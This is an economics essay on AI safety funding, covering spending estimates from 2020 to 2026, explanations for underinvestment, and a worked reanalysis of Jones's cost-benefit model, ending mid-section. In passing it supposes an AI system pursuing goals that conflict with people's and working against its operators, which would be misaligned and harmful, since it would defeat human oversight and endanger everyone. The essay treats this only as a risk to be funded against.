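# Is AI safety underfunded? The 2020 research budget, the sums economists can justify, and the market-failure explanation

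## The claim that AI safety is underfunded, and the economics needed to test it

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Part of the field deals with catastrophes, especially existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many people who work on these dangers, and some economists, think society spends far too little on reducing them. They often call the shortfall a market failure, meaning that private decisions that are sensible for each decision-maker leave everyone worse off than they could be if they cooperated.

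Much of the argument that AI safety is underfunded rests on two numbers, both of which appear in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity.) The first is an estimate that the world spent around 50 million dollars in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, while billions went into making AI more powerful. It comes from *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022), an overview for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The second is the paper's own result that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to eliminate the risk, even if the risk is small. Growiec and Prettner call the underinvestment "colossal". According to the data they use, 10 percent of consumption in the United States alone was about 1.9 trillion dollars in 2023, some 38,000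 times the 2020 estimate for the whole world.

Other versions of the claim start from the value of a life. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, concludes that the United States could justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most of the scenarios he considers. Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than 310 billion dollars a year. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the debate takes place, is titled *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so the claim is that spending should be more than a thousand times higher.

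The 50 million dollars and the 10 percent of consumption measure different things. The 50 million was spent in one past year. The 10 percent is the most that a planner acting for all of humanity would give up to remove the risk completely, with payments running forever from the day AI takes over the world's main decisions. The gap between the two could be very large even if the world spent exactly the right amount.

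### Which catastrophes, and what the money buys

The numbers also cover somewhat different dangers. Jones considers both misuse, such as somebody using expert-level AI in biochemistry to design a virus far deadlier than smallpox, and loss of control, in which an AI system much more capable than people pursues goals that conflict with theirs. Growiec and Prettner model only loss of control, and they regard their result as an understatement because it leaves out misuse and accidents. To reduce misuse, researchers test what a system could help a malicious user do and build safeguards that block such help. To reduce the risk of losing control, they work on alignment (giving a system goals that are compatible with human flourishing), interpretability (working out from a system's internals why it behaves as it does) and control (limits and monitoring that would hold even if the system worked against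 its operators). Policy researchers look for rules that companies and governments could adopt. "AI safety spending" means money that goes to reducing these catastrophic risks. It excludes money spent on making a chatbot more reliable for paying customers, although the same team may do both kinds of work.

### Four sums that are easy to confuse

The debate conflates four quantities: what people spend on AI safety, what private actors would spend if they judged the risk correctly and considered only their own interests, what spending would be best for everyone collectively, and the most that everyone collectively would be willing to pay. A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ.

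Suppose that 80 households and a mill stand below an old dam, which has a 10 percent chance of bursting. A burst would cost each household 100,000 dollars and the mill 2 million, for a total of 10 million dollars. An engineer offers repairs in four stages, at 50,000 dollars each. The stages would lower the chance to 6 percent, then 4, then 3, then 2.7. For simplicity, assume that everyone values a risk at its expected loss.

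Willingness to pay for a perfectly safe dam is then 10 percent of 10 million dollars, or 1 million. Nobody should spend that much, because no available repair makes the dam perfectly safe. Spending is optimal when one more dollar brings one dollar of benefit, which here means buying stages until the next one is worth less than its price. The first stage prevents 400,000 dollars of expected loss, the second 200,000 and the third 100,000. The last prevents only 30,000, which is less than it costs. The valley's residents should therefore buy three stages for 150,000 dollars and accept the remaining 3 percent risk.

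Private buyers would stop sooner. The first stage costs 50,000 dollars and is worth 80,000 to the mill owner, so he would buy it alone. The second is worth only 40,000 to him, so he would not buy it, and no household gains enough from any stage to pay for one by itself. Private spending would therefore be 50,000 dollars. Now suppose the mill owner believes that the engineer has doubled every risk figure. He would then value the first stage at only 40,000 dollars and decline it, so actual spending would be zero.

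| What is true of the dam | Actual spending | Informed private choice | Optimal spending | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer is right | $0 | $50,000 | $150,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The risk is 0.1 percent, and repairs cut it in the same proportions | $0 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| The risk is 10 percent, but the repairs do nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Every row of the budget would be zero, so the budget alone is a poor guide. Willingness to pay is no better, because it stays at a million dollars even if the repairs are useless.

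For AI, Hilton's 50 million dollars is a figure for actual spending, and the 10 percent of consumption is a figure for willingness to pay. Jones tries to estimate optimal spending, which requires him to assume how much of the risk a given amount of money removes. In about a third of his simulations, the best amount is zero. Figures for private choice are the hardest to find. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and argued from economic principles and from other industries, such as early commercial aviation.

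### Putting a price on a small chance of death

Economists express willingness to pay in dollars using the value of a statistical life, which is the total people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, per death avoided. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, they pay $10 million in total and prevent one death on average. US agencies use a value of about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. Jones starts from this figure.

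The result is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States, which is about 85,000 dollars. But it covers the decades of life that a person has left, so he spreads it over the ten or twenty years before the danger arrives. The figure is still an upper limit. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* pointed out that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life in poor countries for about 5,000 dollars, roughly 2,000 times less than the official American value of a life. The commenter was objecting to how the AI figures were framed, but the comparison also shows that huge gaps between the official value of a life and the price of saving one exist outside AI, in a field where few people doubt the risk or the remedy.

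### Why a market might buy too little safety

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that can produce sexual images of real people without their consent, where the harm falls on the victims rather than the developer. Extinction would kill the developers too, but a company with 5,000 employees has only 5,000 of about 8 billion lives at stake, fewer than one in a million, and the rest are external to it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further. In its model of a race between AI developers, a disaster that would hit them all equally cancels out of each one's choice of when to deploy, so making the disaster worse doesn't slow them down.

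A public good is something whose benefit nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not diminish. A lower risk of extinction is a nearly pure case, since no company can sell it only to subscribers. Public goods invite free riding, which means enjoying the benefit while others pay for it. In the valley, each household could pay 625 dollars for the second stage of repairs and gain 2,000 dollars. But a household that keeps its 625 dollars gets the same safer dam if the others pay. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an early research agenda for the field, described extinction risks as market failures because a person who invests in reducing them notices no benefit from doing so. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out a further difficulty with research, which is that a safety laboratory pays its costs up front while the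 findings spill over to everyone else. This is the usual argument for public grants.

These ideas do not imply that companies underinvest in every kind of safety, since customers pay for some of it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it, with harms such as toxic output and misinformation. Competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it does not collect the full value it adds. It therefore has to be worked out case by case where in the industry the shortfall lies and for which harms. The classic argument is strongest for harms on the scale of extinction, where no customer is buying protection for himself.

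### Four explanations for a small budget

One explanation, market failure, supposes that the people in charge see the danger and that money would reduce it, but that each of them has good private reasons not to spend it. Jones told Gilson that AI laboratories are in a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each is better off racing whatever the others do, though all might prefer that everyone slow down. Growiec and Prettner note some evidence for this explanation: the heads of several leading AI companies have put the chance of catastrophe at around 10 to 25 percent and carried on building. The large spending figures don't support it by themselves, because the models behind them don't include a market that could fail. Jones's model has a single representative person deciding for everybody, and Growiec and Prettner's has a benevolent planner.

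*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, acknowledges that the diagnosis depends on two conditions. The catastrophe must be likely and severe enough to outweigh the prize for winning the race, and the racers must take it into account when they decide. The paper treats the second condition as less certain than the first.

Government failure is a different explanation. States routinely supply public goods and can get around free riding by taxing everyone, so companies' unwillingness to pay does not explain why legislatures have not paid either. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special weight on future generations, already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, which would place the failure in public budgeting. *ARCHES* points to short horizons, since policymakers may not plan far beyond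 the current administration. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, observes that Jones does not specify who would do the spending, and takes national governments as the natural candidates. But a country that paid for a safer world would share the benefit with every other country, so free riding can return among states.

Spending may also be low because the people who set budgets think the risk is low. Hilton guessed at a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century, and reported that some experts put it at 0.5 percent and others well above 50 percent. Someone whose estimate is far below that range may spend almost nothing and still be acting consistently with it. There is no failure to explain if the low estimate is right, and if it is wrong, better evidence would do more than a subsidy to correct the mistaken belief.

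The remaining explanation is that people doubt money helps. A commenter on the forum post about Jones's paper asked how much risk a dollar removes, and feared that a government spending 100 billion dollars a year might leave the world in more danger than if it had spent nothing. A reader of Hilton's overview worried that research that makes AI easier to understand or more robust also makes it easier to sell, and could bring powerful systems sooner. A colleague replying for Hilton conceded that some safety work may backfire, but expected people who work towards a goal to make progress on average. Hilton himself said the field had few senior people to train newcomers, which limits how fast it can absorb money no matter how well the research works.

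Several of these explanations can be true at once, each for different people. A company may be racing its rivals while a legislature thinks the danger is science fiction and a foundation cannot find projects worth funding. But the explanations lead to different predictions. If incentives are the cause, developers who say they fear catastrophe would still spend little, and would spend more once a rule also bound their rivals. If low estimates of the risk are the cause, spending would rise and fall with how dangerous people think AI is. If the cause is doubt about effectiveness, even worried donors with money would hold back, and extra funding would produce little measurable progress. If governments are failing by their own standards, they would be neglecting AI risks while paying more per life saved to reduce other hazards.

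## Counts of spending: the 2020 figure and what is spent now

All four explanations depend on the budget being small. It was small in 2020, although the exact amount is uncertain. It is less clearly small in 2026, when donors expect to give about 36 times the 2020 figure.

### Where the 50 million dollars comes from

Hilton published the figure in August 2022, in a sentence that also covers capability spending and is followed by two footnote marks. In the summary Hilton posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, only one of those footnotes has text, and it is about capability spending. The summary lists no grants, salaries or organisations behind the 50 million, so readers cannot reconstruct the sum from it.

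The footnote is also inconsistent with the figure of 50 million dollars. Hilton wrote that even if the world spent only 1 billion dollars a year on capabilities, that would be around 100 times what it spent on reducing the risks, but 1 billion is 20 times 50 million. A factor of 100 would fit a safety budget of 10 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* attributes a similar estimate, 9 million for 2017, to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The footnote may be left over from a draft that used an older number.

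The same overview suggests where the 50 million may have come from. 80,000 Hours had already estimated AI safety spending for 2019 using the grants database of Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. If Hilton's number came from a similar exercise, it covers donors' grants, including grants for policy research, but would leave out the safety teams inside AI companies, most university research and nearly all government money. Open Philanthropy's giving is consistent with this origin, though Hilton's summary doesn't confirm it. The foundation gave about 336 million dollars to AI safety in its first seven or eight years, or between 40 and 50 million a year.

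The 50 million figure also comes without a range. For the number of people in the field, Hilton gave a central estimate of 300 and a 90 percent confidence interval from about 100 to about 1,500. He is unlikely to have known the budget much more precisely than the headcount, so the 50 million is best read as "some tens of millions". It probably excludes work on near-term concerns such as bias and privacy, since Hilton told a commenter that his headcount covered existential safety and not broader AI ethics.

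The field has also changed a great deal since 2020. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center both started in 2021, and Redwood Research, another safety laboratory, expanded that year. 80,000 Hours has replaced the 2022 profile with a new article, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, according to Zershaaneh's announcement on the forum. Growiec and Prettner still used the 2020 figure in 2026.

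### Why some copies say 300 people and others 400

Earlier copies of Hilton's profile put the number of people working directly on existential risk from AI at about 300, and later copies put it at about 400. The figure changed because Hilton replaced a rough estimate with a more careful one on 19 December 2022, not because the field had grown by a third (Hilton, 2023, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*).

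Hilton spent three or four hours on the rough estimate. He went through AI Watch, a database of organisations in the field, and judged what share of each one's staff worked directly on the problem. The better estimate took about two days and combined three counts. The AI Watch count averaged 196 technical researchers and 151 people in strategy and governance. Gavin Leech's count, which Hilton adapted, includes relevant academic work and came to 580 and 100. Stephen McAleese's came to 267 and 81. Hilton combined them with a geometric mean (multiply the three numbers and take the cube root), which limits the effect of one high estimate, and got about 310 technical researchers and 110 others. He rounded the total to 400, with a 90 percent interval from 200 to 1,000.

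Hilton's rules for whom to count matter at least as much as his arithmetic. He left out people still training for the field, engineers whose systems safety researchers happen to use, anyone working on a neighbouring problem such as war between great powers, and his own time writing the profile. His estimate that about 800 more people worked in supporting roles is close to a guess, because one of his calculations for that group gave a 90 percent interval from 2 to 2,357.

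By 2025 the total had grown to about 1,100 full-time equivalents, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. About 600 did technical work at 67 organisations, and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy at 49. The total was 400 in 2022, so it grew by about 40 percent a year. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000. Those subjects are mainly technical, so the count of 600 technical workers may well be too low.

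Readers of the 2025 count also thought it was too low. Its author had estimated the size of each team from staff pages, LinkedIn and publications, and put Google DeepMind's team at 30. One commenter believed it was more than 40. Another noticed that each new edition raised the numbers for earlier years, and calculated that if the pattern continued, the current total would be 50 to 100 percent too low. The author replied that a change of method explained part of the revision. The new version uses each organisation's present staff number for every year since its founding, so it shows DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010.

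### What donors have given since 2020

Only partial figures exist for the years just after 2020. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and for years one of the field's two largest donors, raised his giving as the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum rose. He gave between 15 and 20 million dollars in 2021, much of it for AI safety. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, funded by the fortune of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, gave about 32 million dollars to AI safety between February and August. FTX went bankrupt that November. According to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, the collapse cost the wider effective altruism movement several hundred million dollars a year in expected funding.

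For 2023, the funding overview lists about 46 million dollars from Open Philanthropy, 30 million from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and 4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals. The total is about 80 million, but this counts some money twice because Open Philanthropy gave 3 million to the Long-Term Future Fund that year.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives a fuller count for 2024, totalling 111.2 million dollars. It covers only work on risks from advanced AI and leaves out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. Donors gave roughly 88 million of the total, including 63.6 million from Open Philanthropy. About 13 million came from grant programmes that AI companies had set up, and 10 million came from a programme of the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic research outside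 medicine.

A commenter on the same overview had projected 189 million dollars for 2024. His figure included 30 million for the companies' safety teams and 20 million from the British government, both of which the tally of 111 million leaves out. He also expected 30 million from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit with a large cryptocurrency donation to spend, but the later tally includes only 5 million. Most of the difference between the two totals comes from those two exclusions and his overestimate of the Institute's spending.

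Later figures are much higher. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money in the field, lists grants totaling about $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the total expected for 2026.

Some of the jump probably comes from a change in what people count. The bulletin adds up the public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, one for advanced AI and the other for global catastrophic risks in general. The running total on Open Philanthropy's web page for its AI programme rose more slowly, by about 80 million dollars, from more than 370 million in May 2024 to more than 450 million a year later. If the bulletin is right, the foundation gave nearly as much in 2025 alone as in all the years up to May 2025. It could have made most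 of its 2025 grants late in the year, but more likely, part of the 400 million is money that earlier counts would have excluded. The bulletin also omits any grants Coefficient did not publish, which would make its total too low.

About nine-tenths of the expected 2026 total comes from forecasts for three funders: Coefficient, Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation. For Longview, which advises wealthy donors, the bulletin doubles the rise in the sum shown on Longview's website (from 89 million dollars at the end of 2025 to 266 million in June) to cover the full year. The figure for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a guess of 250 million, based on the 130 million in grants it had made and its plan to give away 1 billion across all its causes. A few donors also appear twice. For instance, Lightcone Commons has its own row, although its money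 comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund.

Not all AI philanthropy is AI safety spending. In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation announced 40.5 million dollars for community groups to support AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity, according to Fortune (2026). The bulletin sensibly records zero for the foundation that year. The foundation's 2026 AI programme covers model safety and biosecurity but also the effects of AI on young people, so even the 250 million serves several purposes. Ten other foundations have promised 500 million over five years to give people outside the industry more say in how AI develops, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) reported. Including that money would add 100 million to the yearly total, but it might not pay for any work on catastrophic risk.

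### Government money

Britain made the largest single public commitment in these counts. In April 2023 its government announced 100 million pounds (about 125 million dollars) for a taskforce on advanced AI models, which became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. This sum is hard to divide by year, and the commenter who entered 20 million dollars for 2024 noted that he did not know how many years the 100 million pounds had to last.

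The US National Science Foundation committed 20 million dollars to safety research over 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy supplied 5 million of that, so taxpayers contributed 15 million. The US and several other countries have also set up safety institutes. None of the counts described here includes the institutes' budgets or any European Union spending, so every total understates public spending by an unknown amount.

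University research is even harder to count, because governments fund broad programmes that contain some safety work. In 2022 Britain's research agency announced 117 million pounds for doctoral training in AI. Responsible and trustworthy AI was one priority, alongside health, defence, agriculture and the creative industries. The full sum would far exceed the specialised grants, but leaving it out would ignore students who may later do relevant work. The funding overview cites rough estimates in which academia contributes about as much to AI safety as effective altruists do. Those estimates include research on topics such as robustness and transparency, which is heavily discounted because it relates only indirectly to catastrophic risk.

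| Year | Donors | Governments | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About $50M in all, with no breakdown | – | – |
| 2021 | $15–20M from Tallinn, not all for AI safety | – | – |
| 2022 | $32M from the FTX Future Fund alone | – | – |
| 2023 | About $80M from three funds | $10M from the US science foundation; £100M announced in Britain for several years | About $32M for in-house teams |
| 2024 | About $88M | $10M from the US science foundation | About $13M in grants, plus about $32M for in-house teams |
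| 2025 | About $550M, on a wider definition | – | – |
| 2026 | About $1.8bn expected | – | – |

A dash means that the counts have no figure, and the real sum may be large. The figure for one year may also include money meant for later years. *Observations on the funding landscape* points out that some grants run for several years and organisations record them differently. A five-year grant can appear in full in the year a foundation approves it, or in five instalments.

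### What companies spend on safety

The 32 million dollars for in-house teams is the funding overview's estimate, and no company reported it. The estimate covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Conjecture, a smaller British company. It multiplies the number of people on each safety team by an average salary, then doubles the result to cover benefits, offices, travel and computing. The doubling is based on the tax returns of two non-profits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. The resulting range is 19 to 54 million dollars a year.

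The overview calls this estimate conservative, since a company like OpenAI probably spends far more on computing than a non-profit does. The omitted computing costs could be very large. If a company spent 10 billion dollars a year on computing and used 1 percent of that for safety research, the cost would be 100 million dollars, or three times the estimate for all four companies' teams.

Published accounts have not settled how much is spent on safety. Hilton used DeepMind's 2020 annual report, which showed expenses of about 1 billion pounds. He treated most of this as capability spending and noted that DeepMind also did some safety work, but he had no separate figure for it. Company accounts from 2026 give more detail about computing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, according to one leading laboratory's accounts, at least 73 percent of its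 compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share would include safety research, along with capability research and the company's own use of its models.

Gan also quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its computing capacity "a single, fungible pool". The company uses it for research, building models, serving paying customers and internal work. Safety is not on that list. Engineers can switch the same chips from a safety experiment to a training run, so a company would have to label each job to know what it spent on safety. Gan's model assumes that 5 percent of compute goes to safety, 50 percent to capability research and 45 percent to customers. Those shares are part of a scenario calibrated to an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and do not measure how any laboratory divides its compute.

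Staff numbers suggest a much larger company effort than the 32 million does. Tom Barnes, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, guessed in 2024 that safety made up 10 to 20 percent of staff at some leading laboratories, including DeepMind. He thought the share was much smaller at OpenAI, and that many other companies near the frontier had no team for catastrophic risks. At a company of 3,000 people, 10 percent would be 300, half of the 600 technical researchers that the 2025 headcount found worldwide. Either Barnes was using "safety" more broadly than the people who compiled the headcount, or the headcount misses a great many company employees, or both.

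### Comparing safety with capability spending

Barnes also produced the widely repeated estimate that for every dollar invested in making AI safe, 250 go to making it more capable. The ratio comes from his report *Navigating Advanced AI*, which Founders Pledge presented in *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*. He explained the arithmetic in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World*. In 2023, philanthropists spent about $100 million on AI safety, while investors put roughly $25 billion into building generative AI, which produces text and images. Barnes considered the ratio conservative.

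In this ratio, the 100 million covers only philanthropy, while the 25 billion includes money invested in companies such as Anthropic. Those companies pay their safety teams out of that money, so some safety spending is counted as capability spending. When the interviewer asked about the companies' own budgets, Barnes guessed that the ratio there was perhaps 100 to 1. He stressed that he did not know, and that people disagree about where safety work ends and capability work begins.

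Other years give very different ratios, mostly because people compare safety with different things. In a footnote, Hilton estimates capability spending for 2020 at 10 billion pounds, assuming that DeepMind, at 1 billion pounds, made up a tenth of the world's effort. His full range is 1 billion to 340 billion dollars, where the upper figure is the entire AI sector's revenue in 2021. Compared with 50 million dollars for safety, that gives a ratio between 20 to 1 and 6,800 to 1. AI Impacts (2023), a research group that studies AI's development, cites data showing that AI companies raised an average of 36 billion dollars a year between January 2018 and August 2020, which would make the ratio about 700 to 1.

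The largest numbers in current use are for capital spending. Tom's Hardware reported that, after their first-quarter results in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about 725 billion dollars for the year, up from 410 billion in 2025. Their capital spending was about 750 times donors' giving in 2025 and would be about 400 times in 2026. Read in sequence, the figures suggest that safety's relative position improved between 2020 and 2023, worsened by 2025 and improved again in 2026. Only the comparison between 2025 and 2026 uses the same measures, and it depends on grants that donors had planned but not yet made.

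Capital spending is a poor measure of capability research. It buys land, buildings, power equipment and chips, most of which last for years. Much of that capacity serves customers, including some who store files or run websites and have no interest in AI. A safety grant mostly pays this year's salaries. Researchers also need less money than data centres do, so there is no reason to expect the two budgets to match, even if society valued safety very highly. A fairer comparison would set safety research against the rest of a laboratory's research budget. Bengio and colleagues, whom Gan cites, used this kind of comparison in 2024 when they demanded that at least a third of AI research and development budgets go to safety and ethical use. But the available counts don't break down spending in the way this comparison requires.

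Even an accountant with full access to a company's books would struggle to separate safety spending from product spending. In the podcast, the interviewer gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed it to align AI systems with human wishes, but it also made chatbots pleasant and useful enough to sell. A company can report an enormous safety budget or almost none for the same work, depending on whether it books the work as safety or product development. Barnes thought interpretability was similar, since knowing what a model is doing helps a company both catch deception and improve the product. He saw the clearest gap in research with little commercial value, such as theoretical work on whether AI systems with very different goals would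 all tend to seek power.

Comparing AI safety with other causes avoids some of these problems, because the figures all cover philanthropy. 80,000 Hours puts charitable spending on climate change at $6 billion to $10 billion in 2024, and spending on ending factory farming at about $400 million. By this measure, spending on AI safety passed spending on ending factory farming in 2025 and may reach a fifth to a third of climate philanthropy in 2026. AI safety is no longer among the very smallest causes. However, climate change also receives large sums from governments and businesses, and the AI safety counts include no comparable spending.

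Headcounts are no easier to compare. In the discussion of the 2025 headcount, one reader pointed to the 16.2 million jobs in renewable energy. The count's author replied that the result depends on the comparison chosen, and gave as extremes the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000 people, and the discovery of the law of gravitation, which took one person. Based on past technical problems he considered similar, he thought a few thousand talented people could make progress. Another reader objected that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

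### Low, central and high counts

The total varies severalfold depending on what counts as AI safety spending, so no single figure suits every purpose. The counts below cover 2025, the last full year, and 2026, for which most of the spending is still forecast.

| Count | What it includes | Company teams? | Product reliability? | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The cost of employing the people who work directly on the problem, in technical research and policy | Yes, but probably undercounted | No | $275M | $350M |
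| Central | Grants by specialised donors for technical research, policy and training | No | Very little | $550M | $1.8bn |
| High | The central count plus generous allowances for companies, universities and governments | Yes | Some | $1.9bn | $3.1bn |

The low count is the 2025 headcount of 1,100 people multiplied by 250,000 dollars each. The 250,000 is twice an assumed average salary of 125,000, following the funding overview's rule that an employee costs twice his or her salary. The 2026 figure uses 1,400 people, on the assumption that the field grew by about a quarter. The low count is lower than the central count partly because donors also pay for things other than direct work, such as courses for newcomers, and partly because a grant approved in one year may pay salaries over the next three. It is the better measure of how much work is going on, while the central count is the better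 measure of how much money donors have committed.

The central count is the sum of the bulletin's rows. It excludes the old estimate of 32 million dollars for company teams because that estimate is too dated and accounts too little for computing costs. Including it would raise the 2025 figure by only 6 percent.

The high count adds the same 1.3 billion dollars in both years. Companies account for 600 million of this, assuming 1,000 safety staff who cost 600,000 dollars each. Barnes's 10 to 20 percent would imply that number of staff for a combined workforce of 5,000 to 10,000. Another 550 million is for universities, on the generous assumption that they still contribute as much as donors did in 2025. The remaining 150 million is for governments, assuming Britain spends its whole 100 million pounds every year. Some money is counted twice, because donors fund university research. The true figure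 could still be higher, since the allowance for companies includes very little computing.

The comparison that started the debate looks less extreme with these counts. Ten percent of American consumption is about 38,000 times the 2020 figure, but about 5,400 times the low count for 2026, 1,100 times the central count and 600 times the high count.

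## Cost-benefit analysis: how much the value of life would justify spending

By the counts above, the world will spend between 350 million and 3.1 billion dollars on AI safety in 2026. Jones calculates that, under his central assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on AI safety every year for ten years. But he measures spending in decades of income and the value of life in years of income, which makes safety work look ten times as cost-effective as his assumptions imply. With matching units, those assumptions justify no spending. A large budget can still pass a cost-benefit test, but only if the risk is well above the 1 percent he assumes or spending reduces it far more effectively than he assumes.

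### How the model works

For a period of about ten years, the one person who stands for everybody in Jones's model divides an income y between consumption, c, and spending to reduce the risk from AI, x. When the period ends, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x). Otherwise the danger is over for good, and the person enjoys a remaining life worth V. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV, where c + x = y.

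Here u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings, and β discounts the future slightly. In the central case, the person is selfish and gives no weight to future generations. The model also assumes that AI will arrive whatever this person does. Jones considered whether to develop AI at all in an earlier paper.

The best amount of spending satisfies what economists call the first-order condition:

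u′(c) = −δ′(x) · βV.

The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is how much that dollar would lower the risk if spent on safety instead, multiplied by the value of surviving. The valley's residents followed the same rule with their dam.

To get numbers, Jones has to say how the risk responds to money. He assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · exp(−αNx).

Without spending, the risk is δ₀, and spending can remove at most a share φ of it. N is the number of people paying, and α is the effectiveness of their spending. Because the curve is exponential, each equal sum removes the same fraction of the removable risk that is left. If a given sum halves the removable risk, spending that sum again leaves a quarter of it.

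| Symbol | Meaning | Central value | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| φ | Share of the risk that money can remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| V/u′ | Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| T | Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
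| θ | Risk aversion | 2 | Fixed |
| β | Discount factor | 0.99 for each year | Fixed |
| W_F | Value placed on future generations | 0 | Fixed |

The 180 is the usual 10 million dollars for a statistical life divided by average American consumption, about 56,000 dollars in 2023. Consumption equals GDP in the model because it has no investment or government. Jones sets income and population to 1 and calculates α from ξ, which is easier to picture, using αN = −T · ln(1 − ξ) = 10 × 0.693 = 6.93. Unlike the value of life, the values of φ and ξ are his own choices, and he cites no measurements of safety research for them.

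### Solving the central case by hand

The danger arrives in ten years, when a 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have 30 left. Jones therefore reduces the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million, which after discounting is worth about 120 years of consumption. Spending can remove half of a 1 percent risk, so the willingness to pay to remove that half is 0.5 × 0.01 × 120 = 0.6 of a year's GDP.

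With θ = 2, the value of an extra dollar of consumption is 1/(1 − s)², where s is the share of income that goes to safety. Putting everything into the first-order condition gives

exp(6.93s) = 6.93 × 0.6 × (1 − s)² = 4.16(1 − s)².

At s = 0.158, the left side is 2.99 and the right side is 2.95. The two sides match almost exactly if the willingness to pay is 0.61, its value before rounding. So the optimum is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP, which would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

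The 4.16 is the return on the first dollar spent, at s = 0. A fourfold return justifies a budget larger than most countries' military spending only because returns fall slowly as spending rises. Spending 10 percent of GDP over the period halves the removable risk, so the next dollar still brings 2.08 in benefits. If the first dollar returned the same 4.16 but returns fell ten times as fast, the optimum would be about 2 percent. Jones assumes the slower decline, and that rate can't be derived from the value of life.

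Jones also gives a rougher estimate without the exponential curve. It multiplies the value of life by the risk and by an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a value of life of 180, he gets 1.8 percent of GDP. The elasticity in the full model is 0.275 in the central case, so that model treats spending as far more effective. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put two question marks over the 0.01 in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*.

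### How far the answer moves

When Jones changes one assumption at a time, optimal spending ranges from 5.9 percent of GDP, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 percent, if the person also cares about one future generation as large as the present one. He then runs the model 10 million times, drawing the uncertain values at random from the ranges in the table. Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP across these runs. It is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of them and exactly zero in 33.1 percent.

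These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose. He treats every value of ξ between 0 and 0.99 as equally likely because nobody knows the true one, but a different distribution reflecting the same uncertainty would give different percentages. If the maximum risk is 10 percent instead of 2, average optimal spending rises to 20.7 percent of GDP, and spending nothing is optimal in only 12.8 percent of runs.

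Zero is the best amount when even the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. In the model this happens when

αN · φδ₀ · βV/u′(y) < 1.

In the central case the left side is 4.16, and it is proportional to the risk. Spending should therefore stop if the risk is below about 0.24 percent (1 percent divided by 4.16), or if the risk is higher but money can remove very little of it.

### Years and decades

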